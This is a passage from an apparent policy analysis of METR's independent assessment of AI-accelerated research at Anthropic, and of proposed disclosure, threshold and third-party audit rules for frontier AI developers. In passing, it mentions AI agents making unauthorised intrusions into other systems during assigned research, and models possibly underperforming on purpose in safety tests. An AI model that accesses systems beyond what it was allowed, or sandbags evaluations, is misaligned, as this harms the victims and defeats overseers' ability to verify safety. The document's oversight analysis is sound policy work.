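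According to Cotra, the company went further in its stock-market filing, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing first became public on 26 October. Cotra, writing on 6 November, dates the statement to that week, so it may come from an amended version. Anthropic had to read METR's report before publication to redact it, so it may well have known the findings when it wrote the statement.

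An investor might object, as in the Alphabet case, that Anthropic had described something as a risk when it had already happened. But the threshold depends on judgement, so the company could reply that it sincerely believed it had not crossed that threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR's researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

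thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw. It includes test scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, amounts of code, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information. Two of its researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed people on the subject, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. Their help probably improved the study, but it also made METR partly dependent on the people whose employer it was assessing.

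The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines many test scores into one number. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that since October 2025 AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That finding relies on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included data from new unreleased models. Thezvi thinks that with only the public models, someone could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

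METR also gave a wider range, saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is METR's judgement about the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, after considering everything it had seen. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the statistical uncertainty in the growth of one index. Infobae prints both ranges, but when news reports quote different ones, it can look as if METR revised its text.

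There are good reasons for the wider range. The index could exaggerate the speed-up because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. Its team disagreed about the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project thought progress had roughly doubled.

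METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but according to Rodriguez these couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with a lot of uncertainty, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

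### Is 1.9 close enough to 2?

Which figure to compare with Anthropic's threshold of 2 depends on how Anthropic reads that threshold. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic asked whether AI had *caused* a sustained doubling, so the figure is 1.7. Under Cotra's summary of the policy, the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible explanation, so the figure is 1.9. Both central estimates are below 2, but neither rules out a doubling.

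The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The true speed-up is larger if AI was already helping during that period, because METR's baseline is then too high, and smaller if Anthropic had an earlier stretch faster than the period's average. In July, Anthropic added an exemption for overall progress that is steady or slowing, but it doesn't clearly apply because METR found that overall progress had become faster.

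METR assessed the August claim in a second report published the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it disputed whether those models were below the threshold, which it called an early warning, and considered it "plausible" that they had crossed it at the time. The two opinions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

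Cotra was less cautious about the situation in October. Based on the report and the policy, it looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Other people had published much larger numbers, which seem to show that Anthropic crossed the threshold long before. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the eightfold figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

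None of these numbers measures the pace of overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Cotra explains how much faster researchers would have to work to double that pace. Her argument is easier to follow with Anthropic's example of the threshold, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year.

| What has to happen | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Two years of overall progress in one year | 9 × 9 = 81 |
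| Efficiency supplies the extra, because computing power still grows only threefold | 81 ÷ 3 = 27, or three normal years of efficiency gains |
| Researchers produce these gains three times as fast, with no extra computing power for experiments | 3² = 9 times as much research labour |

The last step assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new ideas, so progress on efficiency rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for other starting points and arrives at four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

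The same calculation shows how Kwa and Anthropic could both be right. If researchers' labour only doubled, efficiency would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement only weakly supports either number. She considers much higher and much lower values plausible, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

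The result surprised some specialists. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This claim is much stronger than METR's, and it requires every generation of models to keep speeding up the next without running into an obstacle.

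### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

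The redactions cover some of the report's most important parts. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and according to Cotra, it removed METR's reasons for believing AI is the main cause. Readers can therefore see an estimate of how fast Anthropic has been moving, but they can't properly check what explains that pace or whether it will continue.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because describing what speeds up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. But the same reason would justify more secrecy as the acceleration became more serious, which is when outsiders would most need to check the evidence.

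METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the omission more serious because other experts might have read it differently. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without giving it to competitors.

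### Anthropic's reply and its next decision

Anthropic didn't immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the report, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Later that day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on X, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

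McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions, so he and Dario Amodei are the two people who decide whether an assessment against the threshold is adequate. He gave no verdict in his post, but promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and of where it stood against its policy.

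The company began selling shares to the public two weeks later. Investors had less reason than other readers to treat METR's report as bad news, because faster progress could also mean better products.

Anthropic applied the threshold again after METR's report and decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it. But unreleased models can speed up a company's research, and METR's data included three of them. An assessment tied to a released model can easily miss that speedup.

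### How the press reported the study

The Associated Press opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Its reporters mentioned further down that METR's estimate was about "well specified tasks", a narrower claim. They also contrasted the finding with Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. The contrast is fair, though METR had started work a month before that call.

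Infobae included both ranges, the 80% estimate, the redactions and METR's doubts about its own index. Its headline, that Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI, is less precise, because METR measured the company's speed and not its efforts to slow down. Infobae reported that employees in the staff polls thought they could work *up to* 12 times faster, while The Indian Express gave 12 times as the average.

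The German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk Nova made a more serious mistake in *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, reporting that Anthropic had revised the content of the report and the risk assessment. Anthropic had removed evidence, but METR wrote that it was free to share its main conclusions. Listeners could have thought that Anthropic had changed METR's conclusions about the company.

The study is also easy to confuse with the embedded-evaluator programme, because METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October, before the study ended. McCandlish, quoted in later versions of the Associated Press story, said the study was separate and had begun well before the programme. The Indian Express noted that the study was also separate from METR's inquiry into the year's hacking incidents.

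### Who changed the verdict

METR did the most to change what informed outsiders believe. Before its reports, they had a "no" from Anthropic, a few rough estimates in system cards, and arguments based on lines of code. The reports added an independent estimate close to 2 and an opinion that the "no" may have been wrong since July. According to thezvi, the report persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. But METR could do this only because Anthropic invited it in, and METR's opinion doesn't bind the company.

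The press repeated the verdict and, in one case, misreported it. Cotra and thezvi analyzed what it might mean but added no new data. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic came closer to admitting that it would cross the threshold, but it presented this to investors as a business risk, and securities law gave them no say in how the company should respond.

Several institutions had the power to go further. Congress could demand the unredacted report, and critics were still urging it to do so in early November. California's attorney general could ask whether the public risk report was misleading, but that case would be difficult to make because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a whole risk report, whereas METR's November review covered one section.

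Anthropic could have acted soonest. Given an outside estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit well above 2, it could have resolved the uncertainty against itself, as OpenAI did with Astra. Instead, it kept its August answer when it had to decide about Mythos 5.2.

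## Designing disclosure and verification requirements

In November, Anthropic could keep its August answer about automated research because its policy doesn't specify how to treat an estimate that is just below a threshold but has a wide margin of error. Lawmakers can close gaps like this by requiring developers to publish more about their safety claims and by giving someone outside the company the right to check them. Illinois and California both passed laws on outside checks in 2026, and a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill that goes further than either.

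### What developers should have to publish

Each rule in this table responds to a failure that has already happened.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List every safety claim with its evidence | Readers often can't tell which result supports a verdict such as "low risk" | Companies may make vaguer claims |
| Publish the test protocol | Developers and researchers compare scores that measure different things | Staff time, and some risk of spoiling the test |
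| Justify each redaction | Readers can't tell a trivial deletion from a crucial one | Officials have to hold secrets in order to settle disputes |
| Have an outsider compare the public and private versions | METR found that Anthropic's public August report understated how much AI was speeding up research | One or two more people see the secrets |
| Set deadlines for reporting incidents | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion at least 29 days after documenting it | Early reports will contain mistakes |

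A claim list would resemble the inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for conference papers, but a law could apply it to system cards. The list should have at least one entry for every threshold in the developer's framework, so that a company can't leave out an awkward one. Each entry would give the model version, the evidence, the decision that depends on the claim, and the result that would have changed the verdict. That last item would address thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's biology tests.

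The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which can be part of a system card. Companies may still choose vague wording because precise claims are easier to disprove. A fixed set of answers, such as "below", "above" and "cannot tell", would make vague wording harder to use.

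For test protocols, lawmakers could start from STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that initially covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same task, and how they interpreted the result. For tests of safeguards, developers should also report the number of attempts per request and how often the software judge's scores differed from people's. Developers shouldn't publish all the test questions, because later models might learn the answers in training. They can publish the method with a few examples and give the full set only to evaluators.

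Illinois will require developers to describe and justify their redactions, as California already does. A justification is more useful if someone can check it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of frontier developers, would let officials who think a redaction in certain assessment reports is too broad ask the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security to review it. The Under Secretary could read the hidden text and would have 30 days to decide. But one department would then hold secrets from several companies, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive passages at the company's offices.

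Redaction rules alone would not have caught the problem with Anthropic's August report, because a reader can agree with every deletion and still get the wrong impression. Someone who has read both the unredacted and public versions should sign a statement that the public one is fair. This is probably the least burdensome of the five rules. An Illinois auditor will be able to see the unredacted documents. The auditor must check compliance with a section of the law that also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and so may have to report a public version that understates the danger. But the audits are yearly and Anthropic publishes risk reports more often, so a signed statement with each report would be better.

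Whether a reporting deadline applies depends on how the law defines an incident. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and Illinois copied this gap. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition and would give developers 72 hours to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model once they reasonably believed one had occurred. If this rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, the deadline would have been 15 August at the latest, 26 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency.

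Even then the report would have gone to Washington, not to Australia. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether an agent that broke into a website while doing its assigned research was out of control. A clearer rule would cover any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's system and require the company to send the victim a short notice within the same 72 hours. The notice could be wrong in places, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was, so the company would need a way to amend it. The rule should also require the company to search its own records, because when a deadline starts at discovery, a company benefits from not looking.

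### A rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic shows why disclosure isn't enough, since the result also depends on the rule applied to the disclosed figures. The threshold is a doubling, or 2. METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic passes under a point-estimate rule, which compares only the central estimate with the threshold, but fails under an upper-bound rule, which requires the whole interval to be below it.

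If the threshold covers only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, applying METR's 80% share reduces the estimate to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 and the interval to between 1.4 and 2.44.

| Quantity | Estimate and interval | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Below 2 | Not shown to be below 2 |
| Part caused by AI | 1.72 (1.4 to 2.44) | Below 2 | Not shown to be below 2 |

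The second interval is too narrow, because METR was very unsure about the 80% and the calculation treats it as exact.

In this case, only the choice of rule changes the verdict, but the choice of quantity could easily matter at the next measurement. If the overall pace rose to 2.1, the point-estimate rule would put Anthropic above the threshold on overall pace, but AI's part would be 1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.88, which is still below it. Under that rule, the verdict depends on the quantity used for any overall estimate between 2 and 2.25. A company whose estimate fell in that range could choose the quantity that let it carry on, and might sincerely believe that the threshold had always referred to that quantity.

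A framework should therefore fix the quantity, the rule, the baseline period and the method for calculating the interval before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a company could pass the upper-bound rule by picking a method that produces narrow intervals.

The upper-bound rule has a drawback: a company with poor measurements would fail it even if AI had barely sped up its research. Lawmakers could soften the rule by adding a middle outcome. A company would carry on as normal if the whole interval is below 2, and the full safeguards would apply if the whole interval is above 2. If the interval includes 2, as it does here, the company would have to take interim precautions and commission an outside review. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. This would also give companies a useful incentive to measure more precisely, since doing so could free them from the precautions.

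### How deep an outside check goes

Verification deals with evidence that a company can't or won't disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how much an audit can establish.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on what the company says and examines risks across the whole organisation, including those from models it uses only internally. Verification would be continuous and thorough enough to rule out serious deception only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet in January 2026.

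SecureBio's four days with Astra could support an AAL-1 conclusion at most. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as internal records and staff interviews, but the work covered only one subject, and two Anthropic researchers did some of the analysis. If both reports had to state a level, readers would know not to give them equal weight.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. The auditor would list the assumptions behind a conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true, for instance because the developer changed the model. A yearly audit is too infrequent to check individual models at a company that replaces a model after ten weeks. It is better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and whether staff can report problems.

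### Checking compliance and checking the argument

An auditor with good access still has to know what to look for. In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, including whether it ran the promised tests on time and whether the right people approved the release. Most of these questions have clear answers in company records, so the auditor doesn't have to settle how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has promised to commission a yearly review of this kind.

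A company with an undemanding framework can pass an audit easily. The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law, which requires a framework describing how the company approaches ten subjects, from defining thresholds to securing its models against theft, but lets the company decide how strict to be on most of them. Ambiguous wording is also a problem. A reviewer of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of its own framework and the Midas Project's. Reviewers could avoid this by asking the company to define unclear terms at the start of the audit period, before a release depends on them.

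A safety case, by contrast, shows the company's reasoning. The company states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that a model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The smaller claims might be that the tests covered every stage of the work, that the testers elicited the model's best performance, and that the model didn't deliberately underperform. A reviewer who finds a flaw in one of these smaller claims can say exactly how it affects the main claim.

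Breaking the argument into separate claims also shows how doubts add up. If a case depends on eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or about 66%. A company could be confident in every claim and still face about a one-in-three chance that at least one is false. Real cases are less fragile if some claims back up others, though a mistake that could undermine several claims makes them more fragile.

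Safety cases are standard in industries such as nuclear power, but they can become a paperwork exercise. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily assume its model is safe too. The reviewer should therefore see the safety case early enough to delay the release, and should be free to challenge it.

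The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to check that it complies with its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessments of whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The assessor would have to answer the same question as a formal safety case, although the bill doesn't require one.

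The bill defines "good enough" as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Under a simple reading, a model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would find that chance unacceptable, especially if they shared the damage but not the benefits. The definition is at least specific enough for them to dispute, unlike "sufficiently minimize".

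### Who appoints, pays and disciplines the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may avoid unwelcome findings under any of these methods.

| Measure | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can discipline the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but never depending on the result | The audit rules create no licence that the state could revoke | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 |
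| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay market rates | A state agency can suspend or end an auditor's official designation | Law since September 2026, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer, under federal rules on conflicts of interest | The Under Secretary can revoke the licence | A bill introduced in July 2026 |
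| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Nobody | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the law's definitions don't specify what counts as one. METR takes free computing from the companies it assesses, and Accenture helps Anthropic sell its products. It is unclear whether these arrangements would bar METR or Accenture from auditing those companies.

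The auditor's report also reaches the state only after the developer has redacted it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to the full version. The law does exempt any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests the attorney general might still get one by other means. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the one official who can act on a bad audit may see a version with the worst findings redacted.

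California left audits voluntary but gave the state a say in who performs them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending those that misrepresent themselves or have conflicts of interest. Its advisory working groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

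An earlier version of the law would have set up a state commission to write the assessment standards, including an advanced level for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum, according to the California State Assembly. The final law has no such commission, so California will certify auditors without defining what makes a system safe. A second law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

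Voluntary audits will appeal most to companies that expect to pass. SB 813 gives these companies another reason to get audited. When a court hears a claim that an AI system caused harm, it can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit isn't conclusive.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers more power than either state's law does. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text first. The report would have to describe any important limit on access. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have at most 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Amodei asked for a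 similar power in November, four months after the bill appeared.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. A full year of maximum fines for one violation would cost Anthropic $365 million, or about 0.5% of its annual revenue at the recent rate.

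The FRONTIER Act's rules for smaller developers need revision because two clauses appear to conflict. One would let officials see the compliance audit only in redacted form. The other would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, which seems to include the same audit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after 23 July, when the House received the bill and referred it to two committees. Meanwhile, other states may act. The Virginia General Assembly asked a commission to report by 1 November 2026 on verifying organisations and, if it recommended a framework for them, on whether the state could license them.

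All of these measures let the company choose its auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Leading companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, mostly for computing, and 0.05% of that would be about $35 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for too long.

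The fund's power to choose the assessor matters more than its handling of the money. If the fund picks METR to examine OpenAI, OpenAI can't replace METR with a friendlier assessor the next year. But companies could withdraw from a voluntary fund after a bad report, so a government would have to make contributions compulsory. Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards that would work with or without a fund, including standard contract terms and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A long waiting period would shrink an already small pool of experts.

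### Lessons from financial auditing

In a California Legislature analysis of an early version of AB 1405, the bill's author compared AI audits with financial audits. Financial auditing is a useful precedent, partly because it has often failed.

Listed companies in the US have needed outside auditors since the 1930s. The auditor checks the accounts against detailed rules and signs an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company's finances. The opinion doesn't mean the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. Investors mostly understand this because they have had decades to get used to it.

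Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. American accounting firms largely regulated themselves at the time by reviewing one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed.

In 2002 Congress replaced this system with a public board that inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Audit failures continued after the reforms, and they happened in other countries too. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out to be missing, though EY had approved its accounts for years.

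This history is a warning about the industry standards that the White House accord's signatories plan to write together. Companies know a lot about what can be tested and should contribute to the standards. But if they also decide who is qualified to assess them and what happens to a careless assessor, they will roughly recreate the system that passed Andersen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

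Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would bring business to accredited firms like hers. Her complaint matches the text of the accord, so it is sound whatever her motives. Her case for accreditation and professional standards calls for more caution, because these would also keep out some of her competitors. Several of Brundage's co-authors have a similar interest, since they work for METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and other organisations that could carry out the audits they recommend.

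The comparison with accounting breaks down in several places:

- Accountants have agreed rules for counting revenue, while AI evaluators have no settled standard for a safe model. An AI auditor may have to invent the measure as well as apply it.
- Few people are qualified. According to MultiState, the 2028 start date gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will require.
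- Financial auditors can confirm a balance with the company's bank. An AI developer usually holds nearly all the evidence about its own models, and the Hugging Face investigation was an exception because the victim had records too.
- A company's accounts rarely teach its rivals how to make the product, but the evidence behind an AI audit might, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report.

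For now, AI auditors should promise less than financial auditors do. They can say with some confidence that a company ran the tests it promised, or that a public report matches the private version. Nobody can yet sign off on a frontier model's safety as an accountant signs off on a balance sheet.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Audits may give people false comfort. Desai herself gives the example of a company that hires an auditor to check a narrow set of safeguards, passes, and lets customers assume that the whole system is safe. Stating the scope, assurance level and expiry conditions on the first page would help careful readers, though headline writers could still leave them out. Lawmakers could also ban companies from advertising an audit without its main limitations, much as SB 813 requires the state to say that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any AI system.

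It would help if auditors faced penalties for careless work. The FRONTIER Act would put careless verifiers at risk of losing their licences, but it would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Injured victims, or the families of those killed, would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to attract anyone to the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm. Financial auditors have no such protection when investors sue over accounts they certified in an IPO. One compromise would let victims sue negligent verifiers for damages up to a fixed limit that insurers were willing to cover.

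Other critics worry that disclosure could help attackers or speed up competitors. The danger lies mostly in revealing methods, such as how to get past a safeguard or make training more efficient. A model's test score of 40%, with an interval from 30% to 50%, gives a rival little to copy. METR published its estimate for Anthropic while withholding most of the evidence behind it. A developer can keep sensitive details from the public as long as it shows them to an outside auditor and an official under strict security. Sometimes even the conclusion will be sensitive, for example if it reveals that a particular approach works unexpectedly well. The official could then delay publication for a fixed period.

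The hardest objection to answer is that rules may lock in methods that don't work well yet. Disclosure rules mostly avoid this problem because a company can explain any test protocol it uses. For audits, the FRONTIER Act would let each verifier propose its own methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this approach because verifiers would compete and build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which such verifiers would assess.

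Competition can also lower standards if companies choose who evaluates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed. The agencies had long track records, but these provided little information about a kind of loss that hadn't happened yet. Track records in AI would have the same limitation, since a lenient verifier might approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster. The government could keep the variety of methods and remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning a licensed verifier to each developer, at random or through a fund.
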